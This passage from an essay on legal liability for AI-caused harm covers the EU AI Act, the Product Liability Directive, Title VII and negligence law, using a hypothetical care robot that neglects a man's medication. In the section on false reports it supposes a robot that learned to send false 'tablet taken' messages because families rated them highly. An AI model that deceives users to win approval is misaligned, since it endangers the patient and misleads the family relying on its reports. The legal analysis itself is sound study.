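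The AI Act deals with the other two sources of harm mainly through its requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 covers bias in data, such as too few pictures of wheelchair users. Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning, such as the one that made the care robot visit less and less often. These requirements suit unintended harm because they apply to how a company builds its system, whatever the company intended.

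Under the July 2026 amendment, however, they don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act and 2 August 2028 for products that other safety laws already cover. For robots that count as machinery, they will come through the Machinery Regulation instead. A maker that sells a biased detector in the meantime may still break other laws. The European Commission stresses that a system the AI Act permits can be unlawful on other grounds, including EU law against discrimination.

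None of the fines go to the man or his daughter. For compensation, they would have to rely on liability law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 or national negligence rules. The AI Act leaves these laws to determine who is liable, for what damage, whether fault is required and who has the burden of proof. That burden matters a great deal to a family with no access to the robot's old policies or training data. Liability for a defective product also focuses on the product rather than the maker's motives, so it suits harm that a robot learned to cause better than a test of intent does.

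### Motive and effect in American law

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work by sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. One type of claim under it, which Bigman and colleagues put to their participants, requires that the employer intended to discriminate. Another type concerns whether a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, regardless of the employer's intent.

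Suppose a factory robot hands out tasks, and women get fewer of the well-paid ones. If a foreman programmed it to favour men, the women have a good case for intentional discrimination, as long as they can prove what he did. If the robot got the preference from a pretrained model, or learned it in its first week because the first three women it asked were busy, the women have lost just as much pay but will find it very hard to show intent. A claim based on unequal effect would fit all three cases, because the women could support it with figures on who got which tasks.

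The employer's position may change once it sees those figures. If it then rejects a cheap repair without giving a reason, the women have some evidence about its motives. Keeping the robot doesn't automatically make the unequal effect intentional, though, because an employer can know about a gap without wanting it.

American and English civil law already has rules on physical injury that don't depend on intent to harm. Peter Asaro argues that courts can treat robots much as they treat toasters and cars. A manufacturer may be liable for failure to warn if it knew of a danger and didn't tell buyers, or for failing to take proper care if it didn't know of the danger but could easily have foreseen it. These rules address the responsibility gap fairly directly, because neither requires the manufacturer to have predicted what a particular robot would do on a particular day.

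Asaro finds criminal law much harder to apply to robots. A crime requires someone who can understand that an act is wrong, and punishing a robot would neither reform it nor mean anything to it. If no person behind the robot committed an offence, the harm is legally an accident, however bad it was.

### One missed dose, three explanations

Suppose the man misses his tablets and ends up in hospital. His injury and bills are the same whether the cause was a grudge, a biased detector or a misread wave, but the law would treat the three cases differently. The table assumes for now that the robot sent no false reports.

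| Rule | An engineer programmed the neglect | The detector misses wheelchair users | The robot misread his waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes that require intent | The engineer may be guilty | No one to charge | No one to charge |
| EU ban on manipulation and deception | Doesn't apply, because nobody was tricked into a decision | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems, once they apply | The rules on data bias and feedback loops don't fit | Article 10, on bias in data | Article 15, on feedback loops |
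| Failure to take care or to warn | The engineer acted on purpose; the maker may have supervised him badly | Depends on whether the maker tested for the gap and told buyers | Depends on whether misread gestures were foreseeable and what limits the maker set |

In the second row, the ban applies to none of the three behaviours, not even the worst, because it protects people's ability to decide for themselves. A robot that breaks a man's wrist on purpose wouldn't violate the ban either, although other laws certainly cover that.

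The result changes if the engineer hides the neglect behind false daily "tablet taken" messages. The daughter then decides not to visit, and all four conditions of the ban may hold. Only the engineer meant any harm, but the AI Act's fines apply to providers and deployers, the companies that supply an AI system and those that use it in their work. The maker would therefore risk the fine. It could reply that it was a victim too, and its best evidence would be its safeguards, such as having a second person check every change to the software. Those safeguards would matter in the same way if the robot had learned to send the false messages because families rated them highly, and the absence of a guilty engineer would not protect the maker.

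In the other two columns, the outcome depends heavily on what the maker knew and when. If no one had tested the detector on wheelchair users, the family would have to argue that the maker should have done so. If a manager had already received a test report showing the danger, the family could argue that the maker knew and failed to warn them, which is usually easier. The same applies to the waves, since the maker may not expect the first robot to learn to avoid its owner but will know of the problem by the fiftieth.

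A relative can also cause the harm. The AI Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use a system for purely personal purposes, and a nephew who ordered his uncle's robot to stay out of the bedroom might claim this exemption. His claim would fail if the order was part of a crime, because the European Commission doesn't regard criminal activity as purely personal, even if it brings no financial gain. In either case, the maker keeps its own duties and would have to explain why anyone in the flat could tell the robot to stop bringing a patient his medicine.
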